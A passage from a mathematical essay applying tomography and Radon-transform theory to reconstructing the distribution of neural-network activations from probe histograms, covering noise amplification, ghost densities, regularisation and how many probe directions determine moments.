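Existence can fail, because not every collection of histograms comes from a single p. The mean reading in direction w must be w·μ, where μ is the mean activation vector. If probes along two axes both have a mean reading of 1, a probe at 45 degrees to both must have a mean of √2. Histograms from separate samples of text will generally break this rule slightly. Similar rules apply to the averages of the squares, cubes and higher powers of the readings. A failure of existence is the least serious of the three, since we can look for the p whose projections fit the data best.

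The main problem is that continuity also fails, so two very different densities can have nearly equal projections. If a density has fine ripples in one direction, a projection in that direction shows them at full strength. In a slightly different direction, each hyperplane crosses several crests and troughs, which cancel. Finer ripples are visible from fewer directions, and in d dimensions the share of directions that reveal them is inversely proportional to their frequency raised to the power d − 1.

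To measure the loss, we can compare the energy (the squared size, added up over all frequencies) of the density and its projections. Changing to polar coordinates and using the slice theorem gives

∫ |p̂(ξ)|² dξ = ½ ∫∫ |P(w, ω)|² |ω|^(d−1) dω dw

So a component of p at frequency ω has |ω|^(d−1) times the energy of its trace in the data. Energy is the square of size, so the component is |ω|^((d−1)/2) times as large as its trace. Krishnan and Sharafutdinov (2021), in *Ray transform on Sobolev spaces of symmetric tensor fields, I*, give a more general form of this identity and attribute the basic case to unpublished work by Yu. Reshetnyak from about 1960.

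Mathematicians usually express the result with Sobolev norms. The norm ‖·‖ₛ measures the size of a function after multiplying each frequency by roughly |ω|ˢ, so a larger s gives fine detail more weight. Kindermann and Hubmer (2024), in *Norms in sinogram space and stability estimates for the Radon transform*, state the classical estimate for densities that vanish outside a ball:

C₁‖p‖ₛ ≤ ‖Rp‖ₛ₊₍d₋₁₎/₂ ≤ C₂‖p‖ₛ

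where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that don't depend on p. The Radon transform therefore smooths by (d − 1)/2 orders, and inverting it is about as ill-posed as differentiating (d − 1)/2 times. This is half the order of the filter, because backprojection averages over directions and so undoes half of the filter's amplification. Kindermann and Hubmer add that the number (d − 1)/2 belongs to norms based on squares, and that other ways of measuring size can give a different order.

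Terzioglu extends the estimate, which goes back to Frank Natterer, to integrals over k-dimensional flat sets. The smoothing order is k/2, which is (d − 1)/2 for the Radon transform (k = d − 1) and 1/2 for the X-ray transform (k = 1) in any dimension.

### What this means for probes

Recovering a detail requires magnifying its trace in the data, which also magnifies the noise. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies and independent across directions, doubling the frequency of a detail multiplies the noise in it by 2^((d−1)/2). Noise from random sampling is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting this increase would take 2^(d−1) times as much data.

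| Dimension d | Noise factor for each doubling of frequency | Extra data needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 | 4 times |
| 10 | 23 | 512 times |
| 100 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²⁹ times |
| 4,096 | 2 × 10⁶¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹²³² times |

Engineers can manage this in the plane, but at d = 4,096 it rules out recovering fine detail from separate histograms with any realistic amount of data. If the activations occupied a known ten-dimensional subspace, we could work inside it, and the row for d = 10 would apply instead.

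Recording d − 1 probes jointly gives X-ray data, for which the factor is only 1.4 in any dimension. But the joint histogram has d − 1 dimensions, so doubling its resolution multiplies the number of cells by 2^(d−1), or about 5 × 10¹²³² for d = 4,096. Recording probes in small groups doesn't help much. By Terzioglu's estimate, the factor for j joint readings is 2^((d−j)/2), so recording probes in pairs reduces the factor from about 2 × 10⁶¹⁶ to about 1.6 × 10⁶¹⁶.

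The amplification in the table depends on the assumption that errors are independent between directions. It applies to errors that differ from probe to probe, such as those from running each probe on a separate sample, rounding the readings, sorting them into bins, or adding random noise for privacy. If a researcher instead runs all the probes on the same N inputs and keeps exact readings, the histograms are exact projections of the same N points, as Kolouri and colleagues observed, and inverting them would recover those points without error. The researcher would still have to estimate a smooth density from the N points, which is also very difficult in thousands of dimensions.

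The sensitivity to noise also affects the fine detail of p, not its coarse shape. The readings in direction w have mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations. Given enough histograms, an auditor can therefore find μ and Σ by solving linear equations, without taking derivatives. An auditor who needs only these can largely ignore the sensitivity to noise.

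### Directions in a narrow range

So far the projections have covered every direction evenly. Now suppose all the directions lie in a narrow range, as they might if the available probes were all fitted to closely related properties. Exact projections from this range still determine p if p vanishes outside some ball. Activation vectors from a finite set of inputs always meet this condition.

This follows from the averages of (w·h)ᵐ over the inputs, for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each average is a polynomial in the entries of w whose terms all have degree m, and the projections give its values for every w in the range. If two such polynomials agree throughout a small cone of directions, they agree everywhere, so the values in the range determine the polynomial in all directions. Together, the averages determine the power series of p̂, and therefore p.

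This is an example of analytic continuation, which extends a function from a small region to a larger one by using its power series. It works perfectly with exact data but is extremely sensitive to errors. A polynomial of degree 10 can stay between −0.001 and 0.001 for all x from −1 to 1 and still exceed 22,000 at x = 3. If we measured a function from −1 to 1 with an accuracy of 0.001, we couldn't tell whether this polynomial had been added to it, so we would know almost nothing about its value at 3.

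Shepp and Kruskal discuss the same possibility for scanners. Restricting the beams to a narrow range of angles would make the machine cheaper and simpler to build. Scans would also be faster because the X-ray tube would move less, perhaps fast enough to image a beating heart. They note that an explicit inversion exists but involves analytic continuation, and they think noise would probably make it useless in practice. In 1978 they had no theory for measuring how unstable each arrangement of beams was, and they called for one.

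Alfred Louis later worked out the singular values for this case. *The method of the approximate inverse for limited-angle CT* (Hahn, Rigaud and Schmähl, 2025) gives his result for densities on the unit disc. The analysis splits the density into components of degree m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with finer detail at higher degrees. When every direction is measured, the singular values are √(2π/(m + 1)), according to Kirisits and colleagues. They shrink slowly, so inversion amplifies noise only ten times as much at degree 99 as at degree 0.

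When the directions cover only part of the range, each singular value gains an extra factor √λ, where λ is an eigenvalue of an (m + 1) × (m + 1) matrix. If the directions extend an angle Φ to either side of a central direction, the entries on the main diagonal of the matrix are 2Φ/π, and those l places away from it are sin(2lΦ)/(πl). For a total range of 10 degrees out of 180, the smallest eigenvalue makes the noise larger than it would be with all directions by a factor of about

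- 4 for degree 0
- 60 for degree 1
- 1,140 for degree 2

The decay is exponential at higher degrees too. Hahn and colleagues describe the problem with complete data as mildly ill-posed and the limited-angle problem as severely ill-posed. A mildly ill-posed problem magnifies noise by some power of the frequency, while a severely ill-posed one magnifies it exponentially. By this definition the Radon transform is only mildly ill-posed at d = 4,096, even though the power is 2,047.5, so a mildly ill-posed problem can still be very sensitive to noise in high dimensions.

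Hohmann and Holzmann (2015), in *Weighted angle Radon transform*, argue that inversion can become severely ill-posed when some angles carry much less weight than others, even if no angle is missing. This is relevant to fitted probes because their directions, unlike a scanner's, are not evenly spaced.

A monitoring system that records only unusually high and low readings also produces incomplete data, because the recorded hyperplanes all miss some ball in the middle of the space. A theorem of Helgason's, which Boman and Lindskog include in their account, implies that the complete tails of the readings still determine p outside the ball, provided that p falls off fast enough at large distances. But Shepp and Kruskal suspect that this inversion would also be too unstable to use. They describe functions in the plane that fall off more slowly than the theorem requires and have a zero integral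 along every line that misses a disc. These functions are large just outside the disc and can be made as small as one likes farther away.

### Truncation

Regularisation replaces an unstable exact solution with a stable approximation. The simplest method is to truncate the filter at a cut-off frequency Ω, keeping the factor |ω|^(d−1) below Ω and setting it to zero above. This removes the noise above Ω, but also any real detail smaller than about π/Ω. Beckmann and Iske (2016), in *Error estimates and convergence rates for filtered back projection*, study the error that such low-pass filters introduce in the plane even when the data are perfect.

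If neighbouring beams are a distance a apart, Shepp and Kruskal set the cut-off Ω to π/a, because finer detail can't be reliably recovered from the samples. The bin width of a probe's histogram sets a similar limit. Cutting the filter off abruptly at Ω works badly, because its weights then fall off only as 1/t and lines far from a point have too much influence on the density there. If the filter instead declines continuously to zero, its weights fall off at least as fast as 1/t².

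How much detail can be recovered depends heavily on the dimension. Suppose that the signal at some frequency is a million times as strong as the noise, and that p has equally strong detail at all higher frequencies. The noise would equal the signal at a frequency 10¹² times as high in the plane, but at one just 0.7% higher when d = 4,096. In that many dimensions, collecting more data would therefore hardly sharpen the reconstruction.

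Reconstruction errors can also look like real structure. Images from the first commercial CT scanner showed a ring just inside the skull, which people took for part of the anatomy. Shepp and Kruskal report that tests on simulated heads showed it was an artefact of the algorithm. Anyone who tried to reconstruct a density of activations would need similar tests on known densities.

### Tikhonov's penalty

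Andrey Tikhonov's method keeps all the frequencies but penalises large solutions. If y is the noisy data, we choose the p that minimises

‖Rp − y‖² + α‖p − p₀‖²

The first term measures how badly p fits the data, and the second measures how far p is from a prior guess p₀, which is often zero. The number α sets the balance between them. Kirisits and colleagues give the rule of thumb that α should be larger when the data are noisier.

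We can see what the penalty does by looking at one component x with singular value σ. The data for it are σx plus noise. With p₀ = 0, the minimum is at

σ/(σ² + α) times the data

whereas exact inversion would multiply the data by 1/σ. For large σ the two are almost the same. For small σ, exact inversion magnifies the noise without limit, but Tikhonov's factor never exceeds 1/(2√α).

In the example of two probes one degree apart, opposite errors of 0.01 in their readings moved h₂ by about 1.15 under exact inversion. With α = 0.001, the same errors move it by only 0.15, but a true h₂ of 1 is reconstructed as 0.13 even with perfect readings. h₁ shrinks by just 0.05%. The method therefore limits the effect of noise in a badly measured direction mainly by pulling the answer there towards p₀. If we set p₀ to zero because we had no better idea, the 0.13 reflects our choice of penalty more than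 the activation.

For the Radon transform in the plane, the penalty multiplies the true density's component at each frequency ξ by 1/(1 + α‖ξ‖/2π). Tikhonov's method therefore shrinks all frequencies, the high ones most, whereas truncation keeps the low frequencies unchanged and discards the high ones. *On Regularization via Frame Decompositions with Applications in Tomography* (2021) treats both methods as filters applied to the singular values. With p₀ = 0, Tikhonov's solution approaches the smallest one that fits the data as α shrinks towards zero. A different penalty can instead encourage sparse solutions, which have few nonzero entries.

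When the measurements cover only a narrow range of directions, neither method can restore what is missing. Hahn and colleagues found that the components with small singular values contain the information about the missing directions. Truncating them gives much the same streaked image as filtered backprojection. Their own method keeps these components and controls the noise with constraints and edge-preserving denoising. A simple version worked on noisy data simulated on the same grid as the reconstruction, but failed on real measurements and on data computed from exact formulas. It worked on these only after they smoothed the data and represented the density more carefully, which suggests that even the small errors from using a grid had spoiled the result.

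One way to reduce the difficulty is to estimate less than the whole density. Hahn and colleagues compute a weighted average of the density around each point, after working out in advance how to combine the measurements to produce it. Someone studying a network could similarly estimate the share of inputs whose activations fall in one region. If the region is large and has soft edges, this share depends mostly on low frequencies, so noise affects the estimate less.

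We still need an assumption about p to bound the error in the result. Kirisits and colleagues explain that, without prior information about the solution, a regularised answer to an ill-posed problem has no general error bound. A good method approaches the true solution as the noise falls to zero, but it may do so arbitrarily slowly. To guarantee a rate of convergence, we have to assume more, for instance that p is smooth to a known degree.

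## Why finitely many directions leave the density undetermined

The inversion formulas need a projection in every direction, but any real set of probes supplies only finitely many. Even if every histogram were exact, infinitely many densities would fit all of them, and some would look quite different from the true one.

### The nonuniqueness theorem

Smith, Solmon and Wagner (1977), in *Practical and mathematical aspects of the problem of reconstructing objects from radiographs*, proved how much freedom finitely many directions leave in the density. Faridani (2003), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Computed Tomography*, gives the exact statement, which concerns X-rays in any number of dimensions. Take any smooth function f that vanishes outside a bounded region K, a finite list of line directions, and a smaller region K₀ inside K that stays some distance from K's boundary. Then there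 is a smooth ghost that equals f throughout K₀, vanishes outside K, and has a zero integral along every line in the listed directions.

Now let p be the true density and q another smooth density, both zero outside K. The theorem gives a ghost that equals q − p on K₀. Adding it to p gives a function that equals q on K₀ but has the same measured projections as p. The compensating changes lie between K₀ and the edge of K, however thin that gap is. In *Questions of Uniqueness and Resolution in Reconstruction From Projections*, Katz treats the result as a dilemma for radiology, because two objects with the same outline can differ almost arbitrarily inside and still give the same pictures.

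The theorem also covers probes, because X-ray data determine Radon data. For each probe direction w, the X-ray data in one line direction perpendicular to w are enough.

For probes, the unknown function is a density, which can't be negative, but the altered function may be negative in the gap. Requiring it to be nonnegative reduces the freedom to alter the density but doesn't remove it, as an explicit construction shows.

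### Building a ghost

We start with a smooth bump, for example

φ(h) = e^(−1/(1 − ‖h‖²)) if ‖h‖ < 1, and φ(h) = 0 otherwise

This function has derivatives of every order, even at the edge of the ball. For a single probe direction w, pick a vector v perpendicular to w and let g be the derivative of φ along v:

g(h) = v·∇φ(h)

The integral of g along any line parallel to v is the change in φ from one end of the line to the other, which is zero because φ vanishes at both ends. The hyperplane w·h = t consists of lines parallel to v, so Rg(w, t) = 0 for every t, and g is a ghost for w.

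For n directions w₁, …, wₙ, we choose a perpendicular vector for each and differentiate n times:

g = (v₁·∇)(v₂·∇) … (vₙ·∇)φ

We can take the derivatives in any order, so for any probe wₖ we take the one along vₖ last. Then g is the derivative along vₖ of a smooth function that vanishes outside the ball, and the previous argument applies. Also, g is nonzero, because differentiating a nonzero function that vanishes outside the ball gives another nonzero function. If the derivative along v were zero everywhere, the function would be constant on each line parallel to v, and since it vanishes outside the ball, it would be zero.

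The Fourier slice theorem gives the same result. The transform of g is

ĝ(ξ) = iⁿ (v₁·ξ)(v₂·ξ) … (vₙ·ξ) φ̂(ξ)

and at ξ = ωwₖ the factor vₖ·ξ is zero.

Suppose that p is at least c > 0 on the ball where g is nonzero, and let M be the largest value of |g|. If ε is nonzero and between −c/M and c/M, then p + εg is a second density with the same n histograms as p. It is never negative, and it integrates to 1 because g integrates to zero. Every continuous density is above some positive number on some small ball, and we can shrink and move the bump to fit there. So for every continuous density, infinitely many others have the same n histograms.

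A finite cloud of points has no such ball, and a few directions can sometimes determine it, as three directions do for two points in the plane. But clouds of points have ghosts too. Instead of differentiating, we shift and subtract: put a weight of +1 at a point and −1 at the same point moved by v. Starting from the origin, shifts by (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the familiar square, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners, which is a ghost for the two axes. A third shift by (1, −1) handles a probe at 45 degrees. It produces eight weights, two of which cancel, leaving

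- +1 at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, −1)
- −1 at (0, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0)

In both sets of three points, the first coordinates are 0, 1 and 2, the second coordinates are −1, 0 and 1, and the sums of the coordinates are 0, 1 and 2. So these three directions are enough to determine any set of two points, but they can fail to determine a set of three points.

### Ghosts in thousands of dimensions

In the plane, each w has only one perpendicular direction, so this method uses one derivative per probe. In d dimensions, one derivative is enough for any d − 1 probes, because at least one direction v is perpendicular to all of them, and a derivative along v makes all their projections vanish. For d = 4,096, one derivative is enough for 4,095 probes, and 245 are enough for a million.

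A less restrictive construction can produce ghosts with derivatives of much lower order. Let q be any nonzero polynomial whose terms all have degree j and that is zero at every probe direction. If we replace each variable in q with the corresponding derivative and apply the result to φ, we get a ghost, because its Fourier transform iʲq(ξ)φ̂(ξ) is zero along every probe direction. The product (v₁·ξ) … (vₙ·ξ) is one such polynomial, but there may be others of lower degree.

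For degree 2, q(w) = wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries. Each probe imposes one linear equation on those entries, wᵀAw = 0. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, a nonzero solution always exists, as Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2023) prove in *A Cramér–Wold Theorem for Elliptical Distributions*. At d = 4,096 there are 8,390,656 unknowns, so for a million probes there is a ghost with only two derivatives rather than 245.

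The number of derivatives determines how coarse a ghost can be. Integrating by parts shows that a ghost with j derivatives leaves the average of any product of fewer than j coordinates unchanged. With 245 derivatives, the means, the covariances and every other moment up to order 244 stay the same, so the change is extremely subtle. But a ghost with two derivatives changes the covariance matrix by a multiple of A, so a million exact histograms leave some of the correlations between activations undetermined.

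Even infinitely many probes may not be enough to determine the density. Faridani's account includes a theorem that X-rays in infinitely many directions determine any density that vanishes outside some ball. In the plane, this theorem also covers probes. In three dimensions, however, the infinitely many probe directions at 45 degrees to the third axis all satisfy w₁² + w₂² = w₃², so the polynomial ξ₁² + ξ₂² − ξ₃² is zero on all of them and gives a ghost built from second derivatives. To rule out ghosts, the directions must not all be zeros of one such polynomial, and a large number of directions doesn't guarantee that.

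### Different shapes with the same histograms

Some densities with equal projections have plainly different shapes, so a ghost can be more than a small correction to a density. Gardner's *Geometric Tomography* gives an example using a regular polygon with n sides and a copy of it turned by 180/n degrees about its centre. Together, their corners are the corners of a regular polygon with 2n sides. The two original polygons have equal X-rays along every edge direction of this 2n-sided polygon. Its opposite edges are parallel, so there are n such directions.

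Let w be perpendicular to one edge of the 2n-sided polygon. That edge joins a corner of one n-sided polygon to a corner of the other. Reflection in the line through the centre along w swaps these corners, and therefore swaps the two n-sided polygons. It leaves w·h unchanged for every point h, so the two polygons have the same projection onto w.

For n = 4, one network's activations could fill a square evenly while another's fill the same square turned by 45 degrees. Four probes, 45 degrees apart, give identical histograms for both, yet about 17% of the first network's activations lie where the second has none. In general this share is tan²(90°/n), so it falls quickly as we add directions: 33% for the triangle and 0.025% for a polygon with 100 sides. Gardner and Peter McMullen proved that a set of directions leaves a convex shape in the plane undetermined only if the directions come from one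 of these polygons, possibly stretched or sheared. Their theorem doesn't cover densities in general.

The normal distribution is another case where histograms can mislead. If every probe's histogram is an exact bell curve, it is natural to conclude that the activations form a Gaussian cloud. Manjunath and Parthasarathy (2011), in *A note on gaussian distributions in R^n*, give a counterexample for probes at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. With r² = h₁² + h₂², the density is

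p(h) = (1/2π) e^(−r²/2) [1 + η(h₁³h₂ − h₁h₂³) e^(−r²/2)]

This is never negative when |η| ≤ e²/4 ≈ 1.85. It is the standard Gaussian when η = 0 and non-Gaussian for every other permitted η, but all four histograms are always exactly standard bell curves. As before, this is because the transform of the added term contains the factor ξ₁ξ₂(ξ₁² − ξ₂²), which is zero in all four directions.

At the maximum value of η, the density is zero at four points at distance 2 from the origin and twice the Gaussian value at four others. A fifth probe at 22.5 degrees would distinguish this density from a Gaussian, because its histogram would peak about 24% higher than a Gaussian's. But Manjunath and Parthasarathy prove that similar examples exist for any finite list of directions, and in higher dimensions even for joint readings of d − 1 probes at a time.

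Suppose a density never exceeds 1, which we can arrange by choosing the units of h. Gutmann, Kemperman and colleagues (1991) prove in *Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* that, for any finite number of directions, there is another density that takes only the values 0 and 1 and has the same integrals along every line in those directions. So a smooth cloud that thins out gradually has the same finite set of projections as one that is uniform inside some region and empty outside it. We therefore can't tell from these projections alone whether activations form separate clusters with gaps between them.

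### What n directions determine in the plane

CT scanners use finitely many directions and still produce good images, so the data must determine something useful. Logan and Shepp (1975), in *Optimal Reconstruction of a Function from Its Projections*, worked out part of what the data determine for functions that vanish outside the unit disc.

Their argument uses ridge functions, which vary along one direction only. A ridge function has the form ρ(w·h), as does the output of a single neuron. If we average such a function over the activations, we need only one histogram:

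∫ p(h) ρ(w·h) dh = ∫ Rp(w, t) ρ(t) dt

Logan and Shepp prove that every polynomial of degree at most n − 1 in two variables is a sum of n ridge polynomials, one along each of any n different directions. For example,

h₁h₂ = ½(h₁ + h₂)² − ½h₁² − ½h₂²

so probes at 0, 45 and 90 degrees give the average of h₁h₂. In the dataset with a French question and an English statement, the squares of the readings average 1 on each axis and 2 at 45 degrees, so the average of h₁h₂ is 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. For an English question and a French statement, the readings at 45 degrees are zero and the average is −1. The sign tells us whether the questions are the French texts.

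The n projections therefore determine the average of every polynomial of degree n − 1 or less. These averages are enough to find the polynomial of that degree closest to p in the least-squares sense over the disc. All functions that match the data share this closest polynomial, however much they differ otherwise. Shepp and Kruskal comment that this polynomial is not accurate enough for medical images.

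Shepp and Kruskal also report a theorem of B. F. Logan that describes the result in terms of frequencies. Roughly, n projections are enough to reconstruct a function on the unit disc whose frequencies lie below n, but there are ghosts with nearly all their energy at frequencies just above n. The threshold depends on the number of directions but not on their angles, which surprised them and encouraged their interest in scanning from a narrow range of angles.

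Faridani explains that ghosts do little harm in ordinary CT if we know the object has little detail above some frequency b, measure more than b directions, and filter out frequencies above b during reconstruction. Under these conditions, n well-spread directions resolve details of size 2π/n and larger, which for 180 directions is about 3.5% of the disc's radius. Scans with far fewer directions are more vulnerable to ghosts. *Projection-Volume Fidelity Divergence* (2026) deals with three-dimensional CT from 10 to 25 views and gives the infinite family of invisible changes as the basic reason such reconstructions need extra assumptions.

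### How many directions the moments need

In the plane, each extra direction raises the degree of the polynomials that the data determine by one. In higher dimensions, the degree rises much more slowly as directions are added.

The moments of order j are the averages of all products of j coordinates, with repeats allowed. The first-order moments are the means, and the second-order moments give the covariance matrix once we know the means. A probe's histogram gives us the average of (w·h)ʲ, which is a weighted sum of these moments. For d = 2 and j = 2, for instance,

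E[(w·h)²] = w₁² E[h₁²] + 2w₁w₂ E[h₁h₂] + w₂² E[h₂²]

We know w, so we know the weights, and each direction gives one linear equation in the unknown moments of order j. There are C(d + j − 1, j) of these moments, one for each way to divide a total exponent of j among d coordinates. Fewer directions than this leave some of the moments undetermined, but exactly this many, chosen at random, almost surely determine them all. Directions that determine the moments of order j also determine those of every lower order.

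| Dimension d | Means (j = 1) | Second moments (j = 2) | Third moments (j = 3) | Fourth moments (j = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 220 | 715 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 171,700 | 4,421,275 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,390,656 | about 11.5 billion | about 11.7 trillion |

The second moments can be found from a fixed set of directions instead of random ones. Fraiman and colleagues give one such set, which consists of all vectors with one or two coordinates equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The readings of single coordinates give the averages of their squares, and the readings of sums such as h₁ + h₂ then give the averages of the products of pairs of coordinates.

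At d = 4,096, an auditor with separate histograms therefore needs more than eight million probes to find the covariance matrix, because each histogram contributes only one number, the average square of its readings. With paired readings, 4,096 independent probes would be enough. If the activations lie in a known ten-dimensional subspace, the row for d = 10 applies and 55 histograms are enough for the second moments. Knowing the general form of the distribution can also reduce the number of directions needed, sometimes to very few.

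The table also shows why the fact that ghosts in CT have to be finer than the image offers only limited reassurance here. At d = 4,096, a million histograms are enough to determine the means but not all the second moments. Ignoring the ghosts would therefore require an assumption about the covariance matrix, which is a very coarse property of the activations.

### Reconstructions made of the probes' own directions

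Because many functions fit the data, a reconstruction method has to pick one. Logan and Shepp choose the function with the smallest total square, ∫ p(h)² dh, which is also the limit of Tikhonov's method with a prior guess of zero. They prove that this function is a sum of ridge functions along the measured directions:

ρ₁(w₁·h) + ρ₂(w₂·h) + … + ρₙ(wₙ·h)

A ghost has zero projections along the measured directions, so its product with any ridge function along one of those directions integrates to zero. Ghosts are therefore orthogonal to sums of these ridge functions. Every function that fits the data is the sum of a ridge part, which is the same for all of them, and a ghost. By Pythagoras' theorem, the integral of the function's square equals the integral of the ridge part's square plus that of the ghost's square, so the solution with the smallest integral is the one with no ghost.

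To see what this choice does in a table of texts, suppose one histogram shows that 10% of the texts are questions and another that 10% are French. The smallest table with these totals has the following entries.

| | French | English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | −15% | 25% | 10% |
| Statements | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Each entry is half its row total plus half its column total minus 25%, so the table is the sum of a function of the row and a function of the column. It matches both histograms exactly, but its share of French questions is negative because the method does not require positive entries. If half the texts were questions and half were French, every entry would be 25%, whether the questions were all French or all English. The method sets the relationship between the two properties to a default value regardless of the data.

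We also can't treat each ρₖ as the contribution of one probe. Börgers and Quinto (1999), in *On the non-uniqueness of optimal radiation treatment plans*, studied the same kind of sum in cancer treatment, where each radiation beam is a ridge function and the dose at a point is the sum over the beams. They asked whether different beam intensities could produce the same dose, and found that they can wherever the beams overlap. For n beams in the plane, no two of them parallel, there is an n(n − 1)/2-dimensional family of changes that cancel exactly, all of them polynomials of degree at most n − 2. With four directions, for instance, we can use the identity

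h₁² + h₂² = ½(h₁ + h₂)² + ½(h₁ − h₂)²

to move a quadratic term from the axes to the diagonals without changing the sum. In Logan and Shepp's explicit formula, which is for equally spaced angles, each ρₖ depends on all n projections.

Filtered backprojection is also a sum of ridge functions, since it spreads each filtered projection along the lines perpendicular to its direction. Stefanov (2022), in *The Radon transform with finitely many angles*, calculates that with finitely many directions, the Fourier transform of the reconstruction is concentrated entirely on the measured spokes. If an edge in the true density is perpendicular to a measured direction at some point, the reconstruction can also contain a false edge along the entire line tangent to the true edge at that point. The directions of these streaks depend on which directions we measured.

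The same thing happens with activations. Suppose we reconstruct a density inside a ball in 4,096 dimensions from 100 probes, using the smallest solution. Inside the ball, the result varies only within the 100-dimensional space that the probe directions span, and is constant along the other 3,996 dimensions. If one probe is for French, the reconstruction will probably vary along that probe's direction, and if we had used a different probe, it would vary along that one instead. It would therefore be circular to take these directions as evidence of which features the network stores.

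We can partly check a reconstruction by taking a probe that was not used in it and comparing the probe's actual histogram with the one the reconstruction predicts. Someone who inferred a Gaussian cloud from the four bell curves at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees would predict a fifth bell curve at 22.5 degrees, and would be proved wrong because the actual peak there is 24% higher than predicted. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, since some non-Gaussian densities also have bell curves in all five directions.

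## Assumptions under which few directions are enough

Adding a ghost to a density leaves its histograms along the measured directions unchanged but often changes what kind of density it is. For example, a Gaussian plus a ghost is no longer Gaussian. So if we know that p belongs to a restricted class, we may be able to rule out every ghost and determine p from a limited set of directions. The weakest assumptions still require infinitely many directions, and the stronger ones that require only finitely many are less plausible for activations.

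### Moments that grow slowly

In 2007 Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford proved a sharp form of the Cramér-Wold theorem, which Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2025), in *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions*, restate. Let Mⱼ be the average of ‖h‖ʲ under a distribution P. Suppose that every Mⱼ is finite and that

M₁^(−1) + M₂^(−1/2) + M₃^(−1/3) + … = ∞

If P satisfies the condition on moments, and another distribution Q has the same projections as P in a set of directions with positive measure, then P = Q. Q doesn't have to satisfy the condition. A set of directions has positive measure if a direction chosen uniformly at random has a nonzero probability of being in it.

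The proof extends the earlier argument for directions in a narrow range, which treated the averages of (w·h)ʲ as polynomials in the entries of w. Two different polynomials can agree only on a set of measure zero, so if P and Q have the same projections along a set of directions with positive measure, they have the same moments of every order. The condition on the sum then guarantees that no other distribution has the same moments as P. For a Gaussian, the terms shrink like 1/√j, so the sum is infinite. For the lognormal distribution (the exponential of a Gaussian variable), they shrink like e^(−j/2), so the sum is finite, and other distributions share all its moments.

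Activations always satisfy the condition on moments. Computers store numbers in formats that have a largest value, so activation vectors stay inside some ball, and the sum is infinite for any distribution contained in a ball. But no finite list of directions satisfies the condition on directions, because every finite list has measure zero.

### Choosing the directions before or after the distributions

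The theorem implies that if P and Q differ, a single random direction will distinguish them with probability one, provided we fix the pair before drawing the direction. If we instead fix any finite list of directions first, we can build a ghost and hence a pair of distributions that the list can't distinguish.

The non-Gaussian density with bell curves at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees differs from a Gaussian in every other direction, so a random direction distinguishes the two with probability one if the histogram is exact. But the difference at angle φ is proportional to sin 4φ. In the most extreme version, the peak of the histogram is about 24% too high at 22.5 degrees but only 1.7% too high at 1 degree, and detecting the smaller difference takes about 200 times as many readings.

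The order of choice would matter in an audit. Suppose a company states the distribution of its model's activations, and an auditor checks the statement against histograms of the activations along a few directions. If the auditor draws the directions at random after the company makes its statement, any false statement will fail the check, given enough data. If the company knows the directions first, it could in principle pass the check by stating a distribution that differs from the true one by a ghost.

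The distributions of a network's activations at successive training checkpoints form a sequence rather than a pair. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak Convergence from Projections Along a Positive-Measure Set of Directions*, prove that a sequence of distributions converges weakly to a single distribution if its projections converge in every direction in a set of positive measure and each limiting histogram has finite moments that determine it. Weak convergence means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges.

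We don't need to know the limit in advance, or even that one exists. Convergence in d independent directions prevents probability from escaping to infinity, and the polynomial argument then leaves only one possible limit. If all the limiting histograms are bell curves, the limit is Gaussian. Four bell curves could not guarantee this. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik describe it as a qualitative criterion rather than a way to reconstruct a distribution from finite samples.

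### Known shapes in unknown proportions

Suppose that p is a combination of c known densities in unknown proportions:

p = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λ_c p_c

This is an example of a finite-dimensional family, since c numbers specify p. Kennan Smith's nonuniqueness theorem rules out reconstruction in general. But Katz reports that Smith also proved that, for almost every angle, one projection determines an object in a finite-dimensional family.

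If the pₖ are copies of one density with different centres μₖ, then the projected centres w·μₖ are all different for almost every direction w. Copies of one histogram at different positions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so only one set of proportions fits the data.

The result needs some restriction on the family. Take a smooth bump φ and consider densities of the form p₀ + a ∂φ/∂h₁ + b ∂φ/∂h₂, where p₀ is known and a and b are small unknown numbers. The projection in direction w depends on a and b only through aw₁ + bw₂. One histogram therefore gives one equation for two unknowns, whichever direction we choose, so we need a second.

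For probes, this assumption is sometimes reasonable. An auditor who already knew the activation densities for French, English and computer code could estimate from one probe's histogram how much of each a model was processing. A probe fitted to separate the three would work better than a random direction. At d = 4,096, projecting onto a random direction typically shrinks the distance between two densities' centres to about 1/64 of its original value, so the three histograms would overlap heavily and small errors would spoil the estimate.

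### A limited number of points

We can safely assume that the distribution has finite support, because N inputs produce at most N distinct activation vectors. Aladár Heppes proved in 1956 that s + 1 projections onto subspaces determine a distribution on at most s points if the orthogonal complements of any two of the subspaces meet only at zero. When a group of probes together gives the coordinates in a subspace, the orthogonal complement consists of the vectors for which every probe in the group outputs zero. For groups of probes, this condition means that no two groups both output all zeros for the same nonzero vector.

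In the plane, single probes in different directions satisfy this condition, so s + 1 histograms are enough. *Reconstructing discrete measures from projections. Consequences on the empirical Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Tanguy, Flamary and Delon, 2023) uses the corners of the two rotated polygons from the earlier example to show that s histograms may not be enough.

When d is greater than 2, single probes can't satisfy Heppes's condition. Each probe reads zero on a subspace of d − 1 dimensions, and two such subspaces share at least d − 2 dimensions. To satisfy the condition, probes would have to be read jointly in groups of at least d/2, which is 2,048 probes per group at d = 4,096.

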